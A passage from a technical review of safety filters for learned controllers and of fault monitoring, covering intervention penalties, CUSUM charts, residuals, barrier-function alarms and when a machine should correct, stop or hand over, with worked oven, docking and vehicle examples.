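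Markgraf and colleagues prove that both methods have the same best achievable result. But an imperfect critic may still have a slight slope where it should be flat, which can help the first method, whereas the gradient in the second is exactly zero. In a simplified quadrotor example, 50 updates brought the controller to the best safe command without a filter, but not with the filter included by either method. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that projection onto the limit can leave training stuck indefinitely.

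Switching to a backup controller removes the signal entirely because, as Cao and colleagues point out, the executed command then doesn't depend on the raw output.

### Penalising interventions

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

reward − w × (raw − executed)²

With the oven at 80 degrees, the penalty is now 225w for an output of 95 percent and 25w for an output of 85 percent, which pushes the learner toward lower outputs. At 80 percent the penalty disappears, and the ordinary reward can guide the controller to 70 percent.

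In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers in simulation and tested each with the filter on and off. In one task, a spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of another at less than 0.2 metres per second, under a speed limit that fell as it got closer. The table gives averages for ten training runs per method, all with the PPO learning algorithm and a Simplex filter that used a formula for the safe states.

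| Training method | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps corrected per episode, filter on | Steps in violation per episode, filter off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
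| Filter, executed command stored | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

When Hamilton and colleagues switched the filter off, the controllers that had trained with it and without a penalty docked almost as often as before. But they broke a safety limit in about two thirds of their steps, which is about as often as the filter had been correcting them. A filter-off test therefore has to measure safety as well as success at the task. Adding the penalty during training reduced the corrections from 242 per episode to about one without making docking less frequent.

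The penalty worked less well with a filter that simulated the backup controller's path instead of using a formula. Without the penalty, the docking rate fell from 92 to 34 percent when that filter was removed. With the penalty, it still fell from 73 to 46 percent. In a three-dimensional version of the task, controllers with the penalty docked in 89 percent of tests with the filter and 92 percent without it.

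Hamilton and colleagues also found that runs of the same method differed, and that only some controllers came to depend on the filter. Engineers therefore need to test the particular network they will deploy.

The weight w is another difficulty. Markgraf and colleagues tried four values and found that a large weight could seriously harm performance on a pendulum. In a navigation task where the shortest safe route passes close to obstacles, penalties slightly reduced the performance of one of their two learning algorithms.

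### Setting an intervention budget

Wang's intervention budget adjusts the weight automatically. Training minimises the ordinary task loss plus λ × (I − B), where I is the average correction by the barrier filter and B is the budget. After each round, the weight changes to

λ_next = max(0, λ + η × (I − B))

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises while the controller exceeds its budget and falls when it is below.

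The results are hard to interpret because the budget applied to the barrier filter's correction, but almost all of the reduction was in the runtime guard's correction. The training also included a separate penalty for leaving the guard's range, which may account for that reduction. In the guarded tests, the barrier filter's correction hardly changed, going from 0.086 to 0.089 for the large network, from 0.129 to 0.121 for the small one and from 0.140 to 0.138 for the quantum policy. With the guard off, however, the quantum policy with a budget needed less correction from the barrier filter than the copying version.

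Less correction did not always mean a better outcome. For the small network, total correction fell from 0.469 to 0.259, but the violation rose from 0.029 to 0.053 before correction and from 0.050 to 0.363 after it. A controller can avoid interventions by outputting commands that the correction layers leave unchanged, even if those commands make the rooms less comfortable.

### Storing the raw or the executed command

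The learner keeps a record of states, commands and rewards, and the designer has to decide whether to record the command the controller proposed or the one executed after filtering. Storing the executed command worked badly for PPO, even though feeding that command back cures integrator windup. Controllers trained this way never docked in the docking task above. On a pendulum that they had to keep upright for 200 steps, they lasted all 200 with the filter but an average of 65 without it.

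Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the filter's interventions kept these controllers from exploring alternatives. Another probable reason is that algorithms like PPO adjust the probability of commands that the current policy chose, and the filter's commands do not come from that policy. Markgraf and colleagues cite a proof that basic algorithms of this type get an unbiased learning signal if they use the probability of the policy's raw output and the policy has some randomness.

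Another algorithm, SAC, learns from stored older experience and depends less on the current policy. On the pendulum, its controllers lasted all 200 steps with and without the filter, even though Hamilton and colleagues had stored the executed commands. In the docking task, SAC did poorly with every method, so the comparison is not very informative.

### Differentiating through the filter

Markgraf and colleagues compared their two methods on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs each. For a learning algorithm with a deterministic policy, treating the filter as part of the environment usually worked better than differentiating through it. Several runs that differentiated through the filter never converged.

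They then added a remedy to each method. The first got the usual penalty in the reward. For the second, they tried either a loss based on the size of each correction or a second critic that predicts all future corrections. The loss can move an output only as far as the limit, while the second critic can move it further inside because it also accounts for corrections that a command would cause later. In every task, at least one of these two versions matched or beat the penalty method, but the two versions needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For an algorithm with a random policy and a critic that values only states, the two ways of including the filter produced identical controllers.

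Blending, as in the filter by Cao and colleagues, keeps some of the signal. If the backup controller has a weight of λ, changing the raw output by one point changes the executed command by 1 − λ points. In the oven example, λ was 0.27 at 80 degrees, so 73 percent of the effect remained. Blending also reduces random exploration near the limit, since it multiplies the variance of the commands by (1 − λ)². When the backup takes over completely, λ is 1 and the signal is again zero.

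Zhao and colleagues build the correction into the controller, so no later step has to solve an optimisation problem. Their network first calculates an unconstrained output, then replaces it if it breaks a constraint. The unconstrained output still exists inside the network, but an engineer who records only the final output cannot tell whether it was corrected.

### Should the controller be safe without the filter?

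Some researchers treat the controller and filter as one unit and see no harm in the controller relying on the filter. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAITH* that a penalty makes safety and task performance compete within the controller, which is unsafe if the penalty's weight is too small and too cautious if it is too large. They train the controller for the task alone, with the filter as part of the environment.

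Their argument has a mathematical basis. A perfect filter always returns a safe command and never changes a command that was already safe. Relying on such a filter does not lower the best score a controller can reach, which is the same as the best score among controllers that are safe by themselves. The oven's barrier filter is not perfect, because at 80 degrees it cuts a command that was still safe. With α = 0, it would block only commands that take the oven past 90 degrees, and would be perfect as long as the model and thermometer were accurate.

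Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, prove a similar result for two competing robots. If both have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by changing to another safe strategy in the original game. This is because the filter would not have changed that other strategy, so the robot could already have used it in training.

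The experiments so far support this approach. Zhang and colleagues report that a simulated humanoid avoiding a protected region while walking had a safety rate of 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered controller's task score. Wu and colleagues had four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of the field, and a robot that violates a safety rule loses immediately. In 3,900 simulated trials per pairing, their controllers had a higher win rate than eight methods that train the controller itself for safety. But the filters in both studies are learned and only approximate a perfect one, and Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover the controller they deploy.

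Relying on a filter can also allow new behaviour. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the controller chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Controllers trained with a safeguard needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode than those trained without one. But when the researchers fixed the waiting time on a pendulum task, the learned controller behaved like a standard hand-designed one, and the safeguard intervened on 80.6 percent of steps. The controller and safeguard may be safe together, but learning added little in this case.

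Wang, and Hamilton and colleagues, want to know whether the controller is safe by itself. The case for this is strongest where the filter may fail or change. If the oven's filter stops working and raw outputs reach the heater, the controller stuck at 95 percent spoils the parts within seconds, while the one that holds 88 degrees carries on. If the filter has its own thermometer and it reads 5 degrees low, the stuck controller takes the oven to nearly 95 degrees, and the good controller still holds 88. (If both use that thermometer, the good controller holds 93 and spoils the parts too.)

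Changing the filter can cause problems even when the new filter is safe. If engineers replace the barrier filter with a switch to a backup controller, the stuck controller makes the heater chatter. Wu and colleagues' method requires the same filter in training and deployment.

Certifying the controller and filter together is most reasonable when engineers can verify the filter, run it on isolated hardware, keep its version fixed and stop the machine safely if the filter fails. An oven can meet these conditions, because turning off the heater is safe. A controller that is safe without the filter matters more when the filter is learned, when operators can switch it off, when engineers plan to reuse the controller in another machine with a different filter, or when the machine cannot safely stop, as with a drone in flight.

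A controller that relies on its filter also makes later faults harder to notice. In the docking task, controllers trained without a penalty averaged 242 corrections per episode, with a standard deviation of 100. If a failing sensor caused ten more corrections per episode, the increase would be hard to notice amid that variation, but it would stand out in controllers trained with a penalty, which averaged about one.

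## How can a fault be detected while its effects are being corrected?

A monitor can detect a hidden fault by watching a quantity that the correction does not hold steady. In an oven under feedback control, it can watch the heater's power instead of the temperature. When a clamp limits a controller's commands, the monitor can watch the raw output before the clamp is applied. These quantities also vary when nothing is wrong, so the monitor has to separate a fault from ordinary variation. Even a correct alarm may not show which part has failed.

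### Why feedback weakens the evidence

Suppose an oven is set to 200 degrees, an alarm goes off if the temperature strays more than 5 degrees from that target, and the heater suddenly loses a fifth of its effectiveness. At a fixed 60 percent power, the oven would cool by 1.2 degrees a second and set off the alarm in the fifth second. With the controller that accumulates past errors, the oven cools by about 3.3 degrees and then recovers, so the alarm never goes off.

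In *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software*, Esna Ashari and Feron (2018) make the general point that feedback makes faults harder to detect by reducing their effects.

Feedback also keeps the oven in a single operating condition. The power settles at 75 percent, which could mean that the heater has lost a fifth of its effectiveness or that the oven is losing a quarter more heat, perhaps through a worn door seal. Both explanations fit every reading as long as temperature and power stay constant.

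### Trends in command effort

The simplest monitor compares the oven's power with the power a fault-free oven needs. Bainbridge's alarm for unusual movement and Norman's monitor for excessive wheel correction both work this way.

Engineers already use the idea in buildings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2006) describes two fault-detection tools for ventilation equipment that need only the sensor data and control signals the equipment normally has. One of them applies control charts to variable-air-volume boxes, which regulate the flow of air into individual rooms. *Application of Control Charts for Detecting Faults in Variable-Air-Volume Boxes* (Schein and House) reports that the charts detected every fault introduced in emulation and laboratory tests, as well as two unintended faults, with no false alarms.

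These charts use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they amount to something. For an increase in power, the formula is

S_next = max(0, S + z − k)

and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold H. Here z is the deviation of the latest value from normal, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. In a healthy oven, S keeps returning to zero because z averages zero and the formula subtracts k at every step. If z averages more than k, S climbs.

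Suppose door openings, draughts and thermometer noise make the heater's raw output vary around 60 percent, with a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 10 points and no connection between one step and the next. An 8 percent loss of effectiveness raises the average to about 65, so z now averages 0.5. A common choice for k is half the shift to be detected, here 0.25. By a standard approximation, the threshold has these effects:

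| Threshold H | Average delay after the fault | Average time between false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 29 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 12 | 45 seconds | 95 minutes |
| 20 | 77 seconds | 3.7 days |

Raising H from 12 to 20 adds about half a minute to the delay and makes false alarms about 55 times rarer. That is a very good trade-off for a heater that wears slowly, but a poor one if the oven could be damaged within a minute. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, warns that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

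### Counting clamps or keeping raw outputs

Suppose a clamp keeps the heater's power between 40 and 80 percent. With the healthy heater, each limit is 2 standard deviations from the mean raw output, and the clamp changes about 4.6 percent of raw outputs. When the mean moves to 65 percent, the upper limit is 1.5 standard deviations away and the lower limit is 2.5. The clamp then changes about 7.3 percent of raw outputs, 6.7 percent at the top and 0.6 percent at the bottom.

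An engineer could use the intervention rate as a health signal. Over 1,000 independent steps, the expected number of interventions rises from about 46 to 73. The count in a healthy oven has a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.0455 × 0.9545) ≈ 6.6

so the increase is about 4 standard deviations. That is hard to put down to chance.

The average raw output is a much stronger signal than the number of clamps. Its standard error over 1,000 steps is 10/√1,000, or about 0.32 points, so a shift of 5 points is about 16 standard errors. Averaging over 70 steps gives roughly as much evidence as counting clamps over 1,000.

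Adding up the sizes of the corrections is barely better for detecting the fault than counting them. The average gap between raw output and executed command rises from 0.17 to 0.31 points, a change of 4.3 standard deviations over 1,000 steps. Neither method uses the roughly 95 percent of outputs that stayed within the limits, even though those outputs shifted too.

The gap is more useful for detecting rare, extreme outputs. If a computer fault produces a raw output of 140 percent once in 1,000 steps, it adds one intervention to the usual 46 and moves the average by 0.08 points, changes too small to notice. But the gap on that step is 60 points. In a healthy oven, the raw output would exceed even 110 percent only about three times in 10 million steps.

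Raw values are therefore more useful than a count of clamps, because an engineer can calculate the average, the gap and the count from the raw values but can't recover the raw values from the count. In this example, the average executed command would reveal the fault nearly as well as the average raw output, because the clamp seldom acts. The executed command stops being useful when the clamp acts most of the time, as it did with the badly worn heater at full power.

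### When steps are not independent

An oven's successive readings resemble each other, because a draught that cools the oven now is probably still there a second later. Suppose each raw output has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically over time. For estimating an average, n such steps are worth only about

n × (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9)

independent ones. A thousand steps then count as 53, and the shift of 5 points shrinks from 16 standard errors to 3.6.

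The clamp count also becomes a weaker signal, because interventions now arrive in clusters. Its increase is now 1.7 standard deviations, down from about 4, and a healthy oven would often show a rise of that size. The average remains the better signal, but the monitor would need about 19,000 steps, or more than five hours, to reach 16 standard errors again. An engineer who overlooks the correlation will also set the CUSUM threshold too low and get far more false alarms than the table indicates.

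### An intervention rate can change without a fault

If the oven starts drying a product that needs an open vent, it may lose 65 units of heat a second instead of 60. The average raw output then rises to 65 and the clamp acts on 7.3 percent of steps. These figures are the same as for the worn heater, even though the oven has no fault.

A monitor should therefore compare periods with the same product, similar room temperature and the same software. Even then, the filter may have changed. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that adjusts its criterion for switching to a safe policy based on the errors it observes in its own predictions. The rate of corrections can then rise or fall because the criterion changed, even though the controller and its task stayed the same.

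It also helps to count each kind of intervention separately, as Wang did for the two layers in the building experiment. Otherwise, as Or notes, it is unclear which rule triggered the alarm. A combined total would rise by the same amount after 20 more clamps or 20 more rejected NaNs, but the NaNs would point to a software defect.

### Residuals from a plant model

A residual adjusts for changes in the command by using a model of the plant. The usual definition is

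r = y − ŷ

where y is the measurement and ŷ is the model's prediction. The monitor raises an alarm when the size of r exceeds a threshold. For the oven, the prediction of the next temperature is T + 0.1 × (u − 60), so with an accurate thermometer the residual is

r = 0.1 × (p − 1) × u

The residual is zero when the heater is healthy. With p at 0.8 and the power at 75 percent, the residual is −1.5 degrees on every step even though the oven stays at 200 degrees, because the model predicts that the oven should be warming.

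The model has to use the executed command. If it used a raw output of 140 percent when the clamp sent 100 percent, it would predict a temperature 4 degrees too high, and a healthy heater would appear faulty.

At a steady temperature, the residual is −0.1 × (u − 60), which contains the same information as the power. The residual is more useful when the oven is warming up or the target is changing. The power then swings widely even without a fault, so its trend is hard to interpret, but the model gives a different expected temperature for each command.

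How well a residual reveals faults depends on the accuracy of the model used to compute it. If the oven's heat loss normally varies by up to 10 units, the residual varies by up to 1 degree without any fault. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms from this variation can also miss any loss of heater effectiveness up to about 14 percent.

Most practical monitors use an observer, a running simulation that corrects its own state a little after each measurement. In the equations that Esna Ashari and Feron use for the simplest kind of observer, the controller drops out of the residual if the model is exact and the fault acts as an added force. Feedback then makes the fault harder to see in the measured motion but not in the residual. In practice, models are inexact and the effects of many faults, like the worn heater, depend on the command, so feedback can affect the residual.

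### Tests on a laboratory helicopter

Esna Ashari and Feron tested three kinds of observer on a small laboratory helicopter under feedback control. In the first experiment, they applied a horizontal force, then put a small mass on one propeller and later a heavy mass on the main arm. All three observers responded to every fault.

The second experiment was closer to a worn heater. Ten seconds into a 30-second run, the software reduced the command reaching one motor to 95 percent and the command reaching the other to 30 percent, while the monitor still received the full commands. With the simplest observer, two of the three residuals changed, but one of those changes disappeared after a few seconds, once the helicopter had settled, so a later check of that residual would have missed the fault. With another observer, the changes in two residuals lasted.

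Esna Ashari and Feron present these results as graphs, without detection delays or false-alarm rates. They calculated from the simplest observer's equations that it should settle within 0.85 seconds, but this is not a measured delay. A motor that loses 70 percent of its command also has a large fault, so the experiment provides little evidence about early wear.

### Alarms based on a barrier function

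Some monitors look only for faults that threaten safety. Ballotta, Peruffo and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection via output-based barrier functions*, calculate a safety margin h directly from the measurements. In the notation used earlier for safety filters, and with their simplest choice of rule, the alarm goes off when

h_next < (1 − a) × h + β

Here a is the fraction of the margin that a healthy plant may lose in one step, and β is an allowance for noise. A barrier filter uses a similar formula to choose a command, but here it is used to check what the plant has just done. If the noise and the fault stay within known bounds, the designer can calculate a region in which every dangerous fault sets off the alarm at least a chosen number of steps before the plant becomes unsafe.

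Ballotta and colleagues compared this monitor with a Kalman filter, an observer that weighs the model against the measurements according to how noisy each is. Its alarm used the residuals from the last 10 steps. Each simulation lasted 100 steps, with a fault after step 30, and they ran 150 simulations of the linear system for each type of noise.

| System and noise | Monitor | False detections | Missed detections | Average delay in steps |
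| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, normal | Kalman filter | 1.5% | 27.5% | 18.4 |
| Linear, normal | Barrier function | 12.9% | 9.8% | 2.8 |
| Linear, uniform | Kalman filter | 97.5% | 0.04% | 1.0 |
| Linear, uniform | Barrier function | 10.1% | 0.25% | 1.1 |
| Nonlinear, normal | Kalman filter | 0.5% | 47.9% | 29.9 |
| Nonlinear, normal | Barrier function | 25.1% | 35.1% | 1.9 |
| Nonlinear, uniform | Kalman filter | 9.3% | 57.8% | 25.3 |
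| Nonlinear, uniform | Barrier function | 9.6% | 43.7% | 3.1 |

The barrier monitor was usually much faster, but it raised many more false alarms when the noise was normally distributed. A lower threshold might have made the Kalman filter faster too. The last pair of rows gives the fairest comparison, because both methods had almost the same rate of false detections. There, the barrier monitor was about eight times as fast and missed fewer faults.

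They also simulated three connected water tanks under feedback control, with one pump stuck at full flow. The alarm went off 100 steps after the fault, when the water levels had hardly changed. At the stated step length of 0.01 seconds, the delay is 1 second, although the paper gives it as 0.1 seconds.

This monitor is designed to ignore faults that don't threaten safety, and a well-compensated fault doesn't threaten safety until the actuator runs out of reserve. An oven that holds 200 degrees with a worn heater keeps its full safety margin, so the monitor wouldn't report the wear. The monitor can help decide when to stop a machine, but maintenance staff also need one that measures how hard the actuator is working.

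When the barrier function is learned, an alarm can mean that the function is wrong rather than that a part has failed. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) treats an alarm first as statistical evidence against the learned function, and the decision to stop the machine is separate.

### Neural fault detectors

A neural network can learn to recognise faults from examples, without a plant model. In *Model-Free Neural Fault Detection and Isolation for Safe Control*, Garg, Dawson and colleagues (2023) trained one to detect a dead motor on a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone. Its inputs were the last 100 steps of motor commands and of measured position and rotation rates, and it gave a separate output for each motor.

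Garg and colleagues tested the network on 200 flights for each of the four motors, with the fault occurring halfway through, and on 200 flights without a fault. Each flight lasted 200 steps. They plotted accuracy against the number of steps since the failure, and the network did about as well as versions that also received residuals from a plant model. When the researchers changed the drone's physical parameters by more than 40 percent, the network's accuracy fell only slightly, while that of the model-based versions dropped sharply.

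In a demonstration, motor 2 failed after one second, and the system switched to a controller designed for a failed motor, which kept the drone at a safe height. But a motor that stops completely is much easier to detect than one that has lost 8 percent of its thrust, and the study left partial failures for future work. The accuracy score is also based only on whichever is worse, missed faults or false alarms. Even a low error rate per decision can produce frequent false alarms. A detector that makes 100 decisions a second and wrongly reports a fault in 0.1 percent of them raises a false alarm about every 10 seconds.

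*Who Improves the Robot?* cites SAFE, a detector that uses a robot policy's internal features to recognise when a task is failing. Conformal calibration, the method used earlier to set a learned filter's threshold, can bound the detector's rate of false alarms on successful runs, under the same assumption as before. It does not guarantee that the detector will detect a failure.

### Independent sensors

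A constant thermometer error leaves no residual in the simplified oven, so detecting it requires other evidence. With a second thermometer, the monitor can check the difference between the two readings. If each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so an error of 5 degrees is easy to detect from a single pair of readings.

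The second sensor can measure something different from the first. For example, a meter on the heater's electricity supply shows whether the heater draws 75 percent of full power when the command is 75 percent. The heater draws less than that if part of its element has burnt out, but the normal amount if the door seal has worn.

Sometimes the command can serve as the second source. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults For a PEM Electrolyzer* (Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues, 2026) simulates a device that makes hydrogen by passing a current through water. When its current sensor reads 2 amperes too high, the controller lowers the true current by 2 amperes, and the reading returns to its target. But the controller now needs a smaller command to produce that reading, so the monitor checks the relationship between reading and command, adjusting for the supply voltage.

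Ait Ziane and colleagues tested an error of 2 amperes with a constant supply voltage and one of −4 amperes with a varying voltage. They set the alarm for errors of at least 0.5 amperes. In both cases, the residual crossed the threshold very soon after the fault, though they give neither an exact delay nor a false-alarm rate. The test was easy because the measurement noise had a standard deviation of only 0.023 amperes. A change in the electrolyser itself could also alter the relationship, and the simulations did not test whether the monitor can distinguish this from a sensor fault.

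### Compensating for the estimated fault

After detecting the error, the electrolyser's software subtracts its estimate of the error from the reading, and the true current returns to its target. The software makes this correction only once the system has settled, so the true current is wrong for a while after the fault.

*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) uses a similar method with a learned controller on a simulated quadcopter. The observer treats each possible fault as an extra unknown and estimates it along with the drone's motion. The software then subtracts the fault estimates from the measurements and commands. In one scenario, two actuator faults began at 50 seconds and sensor faults followed at 60 and 70 seconds, and the drone continued to follow its intended path. The published results cover how closely the estimates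 and the path matched their targets, but not detection delays or false alarms.

Disturbances to the drone make the estimates inexact. Wafi proves that the error stays within a bound, which grows with the size of the disturbances and with how fast the fault changes. A gust of wind can therefore look like a small motor fault, and the software would then alter a correct command.

This kind of compensation can also hide a fault, because the corrected reading looks normal and the machine performs normally. The estimate may then be the only clear sign that a sensor has failed, so designers should connect it to an alarm as well as to the controller.

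### Small deliberate test inputs

All the monitors described so far are passive, meaning they only observe. An active monitor adds a small signal to the command and checks the response. This can distinguish a weak heater from a leaking door, which look identical while the oven is steady at 75 percent power.

Suppose the monitor raises the power by 10 points for one second. The oven warms by 1 degree if the heater is healthy and the door is leaking, but by only 0.8 degrees if the heater is at 80 percent effectiveness. If the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, one test is not enough to tell these faults apart, but averaging about 200 tests makes the 0.2-degree difference equal to 4 standard errors. Alternating between raising and lowering the power keeps the average temperature unchanged. With changes of 20 points, about 50 tests are enough, but each one disturbs the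 oven twice as much.

*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) describes software that chooses such signals automatically. In a simulated feedback system, the software identified the correct model after 400 steps, choosing from five candidates whose listed parameters differed by at most 2 percent. The designer limited the test signal's energy to keep the disturbance small.

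Sometimes an engineer can tell faults apart during normal operation, without adding a test signal. When the oven warms up at full power, the temperature rises by 2 degrees a second with the weak heater, and by 2.5 with a healthy heater and the leaking door. Recording the rate at every cold start is therefore enough to distinguish the two faults. Both methods may be unavailable on a machine that never changes its operating condition, or one where even a small disturbance is dangerous.

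### Detecting a fault and locating it

Detecting a fault means finding that something is wrong. Finding which part is responsible, which engineers call isolation, requires several signals that respond differently to different faults.

*Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) shows the usual procedure on a simulated car engine under feedback control. The researchers started with seven residuals and set the thresholds from fault-free data, balancing false alarms against missed faults. They then simulated each fault and recorded which residuals crossed their thresholds in a fault sensitivity matrix. If two faults produce the same pattern, the monitor needs another residual to tell them apart.

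For the simplified oven at a steady temperature, the matrix could look like this:

| Fault | Plant-model residual | Difference between thermometers | Power drawn differs from command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the heater burnt out | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worn door seal | Yes | No | No |
| Control thermometer reads low | No | Yes | No |
| Second thermometer reads low | No | Yes | No |
| Faulty power meter | No | No | Yes |

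The two thermometer faults produce the same pattern, so telling them apart requires a third thermometer. The matrix also covers only one fault at a time. For example, a worn door seal and a faulty power meter together would produce the same pattern as a burnt-out heater.

An observer can be designed to ignore one fault and respond to another. Esna Ashari and Feron used three such observers on the helicopter, and each responded to only one of the three faults in the first experiment. The method requires at least as many measurements as faults to ignore, and the remaining faults must affect the measurements differently from the ignored ones. With a single thermometer, an oven monitor that ignores changes in heat loss also ignores a weak heater, because both affect the temperature in the same way.

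### Faults that escape the monitor

If the controller and the monitor depend on the same faulty part, they can agree and both be wrong. Gao and colleagues write that a safety filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified bounds on their error. In the simplified oven, a thermometer that reads 5 degrees low exceeds an error bound of 1 degree, but a check that relies only on that thermometer cannot detect this. Running the monitor on a separate computer does not help if the monitor receives the same reading.

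An attacker who knows the plant model can also design false data that keep a residual below its alarm threshold, as Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*.

A monitor's baseline can also include the fault. If engineers set up the monitor when the heater has already lost a tenth of its effectiveness, it treats 66.7 percent as the healthy power. A monitor that updates its baseline automatically can likewise come to treat slow wear as normal. In the heater that declines evenly from full effectiveness to 60 percent over 400 days, the steady power never rises by more than about 1.2 points in a week. An alarm set at 5 points above the previous week's average would never go off, even as the heater used up its entire reserve. A fixed baseline from a heater known to be healthy would catch this decline, but engineers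 would have to measure it again whenever they replaced the heater or changed the oven's insulation.

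## When should a system correct, and when should it stop or hand over?

Correcting an abnormal output is reasonable when the information behind the correction is still reliable and somebody will learn of the fault in time to repair it. If either condition fails, the system needs to reduce its performance, stop or hand over to a person, depending on which of these the machine can do.

### Five responses

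| Response | Time it needs | Actuator authority it needs | Human readiness it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct silently | Less than one control step | Enough to carry out the corrected command | None at first, but the operator may later have to take over unprepared |
| Correct and report | Less than one control step, then hours or days for the repair | Enough to carry out the corrected command | Somebody who reads the report and can act on it |
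| Continue with reduced performance | Long enough to slow down or shed load | Enough for the reduced task, with some in reserve | Somebody who can arrange a repair and accept lower output |
| Switch to a safe state | Long enough to reach that state | Full use of whatever takes the machine there, such as brakes | Somebody to inspect and restart the machine |
| Hand over to a person | Seconds or minutes for the person to understand the situation | Controls that still work | A trained person who is paying attention |

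*Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, defines a safe state as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. For the oven, this means the heater is off.

A system can use these responses in sequence. If the oven is at 200 degrees and must stay below 210, a heater stuck at full power breaks the limit in the third second. No operator could reliably take over that fast, so the correction layer has to cut the power first and then call the operator.

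Correcting an output is the wrong response when the correction relies on the faulty information. In the earlier bit-flip example, the oven was at 212 degrees and a clamp turned the corrupted output of 140 percent into full power. Turning the heater off would have been better, because that is safe at any temperature.

Hobbs and colleagues list a similar requirement for the F-16's automatic recovery system, which must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed. If the navigation unit has failed, for example, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. But the pilot needs to know when this protection is unavailable.

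### Machines that cannot simply stop

Shutting down an oven ruins at most a batch of parts, but an aeroplane in flight has no equally safe way to stop. Its closest option is to fly in a safe circle, which requires thrust, working control surfaces and a good estimate of position, and can continue only until the fuel runs out.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car-safety standard ISO 26262, uses the term "emergency operation" for the time between reacting to a fault and reaching a safe state. The emergency operation tolerance time is the longest this can last without an unreasonable level of risk.

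A car can stop easily, but stopping may not be safe. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 5 seconds and 75 metres. But it may stop in a live traffic lane, and crashes have happened after cars stopped on freeways. If it slows steadily over 20 seconds to reach the shoulder, it travels 300 metres and needs working steering, brakes and sensors throughout. UL Solutions' *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* argues that automated vehicles need enough redundancy, typically from independent hardware, to continue full operation after detecting a fault.

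Handing over to the driver doesn't remove this need, because something has to steer the car until the driver is ready. If the driver takes 10 seconds to look up and understand the road, the car covers 300 metres in that time. Drivers may take longer. Pilots in the United Airlines simulator study needed at least 30 seconds, though no alarm had alerted them to the problem.

Reducing speed gives everyone more time. At half the speed, the same car stops in about 19 metres. On a freeway, though, a car doing 34 miles per hour is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

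### What silence costs

Suppose a learned controller develops a fault once per 1,000 hours on average, and its safety filter fails independently once per 100,000 hours on average. While the filter works, it corrects every bad command, so an accident happens only if the filter fails while the controller is faulty.

If each fault lasts D hours before somebody repairs it, the controller is faulty for a fraction D / (1,000 + D) of the time. The accident rate per hour is therefore

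(1 / 100,000) × D / (1,000 + D)

| Time until repair | Share of time the controller is faulty | Accidents per million hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 1 day | 2.3% | 0.23 |
| 1 week | 14% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 hours | 50% | 5 |
| Never | Nearly 100% | 10 |

If each fault is repaired in one hour, the accident rate is about 1 in 100 million per hour. If each fault goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the rate is 5 in a million per hour, about 500 times higher, even though the controller and the filter are equally reliable in both cases. For 1,000 machines that each run 8,000 hours a year, the rate rises from about one accident every 12 years to 40 a year.

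The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Both parts fail at constant rates, however old they are.
- The machine keeps running while the controller is faulty.
- A working filter never misses a bad command, and working harder doesn't wear it out.
- Somebody notices at once when the filter fails, and stops the machine until it works again.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a failed filter shows no sign of failure while it has nothing to correct. Suppose staff repair every controller fault within an hour, but a filter failure stays hidden for 1,000 hours. There is a 63 percent chance that the controller develops a fault in that time, so the accident rate is about 6 in a million per hour, and prompt repair of the controller achieves almost nothing. Testing the filter every 24 hours would cut the rate to about 0.13 in a million.

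The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose one in ten filter failures comes from a power surge that also disrupts the controller. Those surges alone cause one accident per million hours, regardless of how quickly faults are repaired. The total accident rate is about 1 per million hours with prompt repair and 5.5 per million hours when faults last 1,000 hours. Leaving faults unreported therefore makes the rate only about 5 times higher, instead of 500 times.

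ISO's vocabulary calls this a common cause failure and gives an example similar to the oven. A system compares the readings of two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 degrees or more as a fault. If both sensors fail but their readings still differ by less than 5 degrees, the system does not detect the fault.

### Latent faults in safety standards

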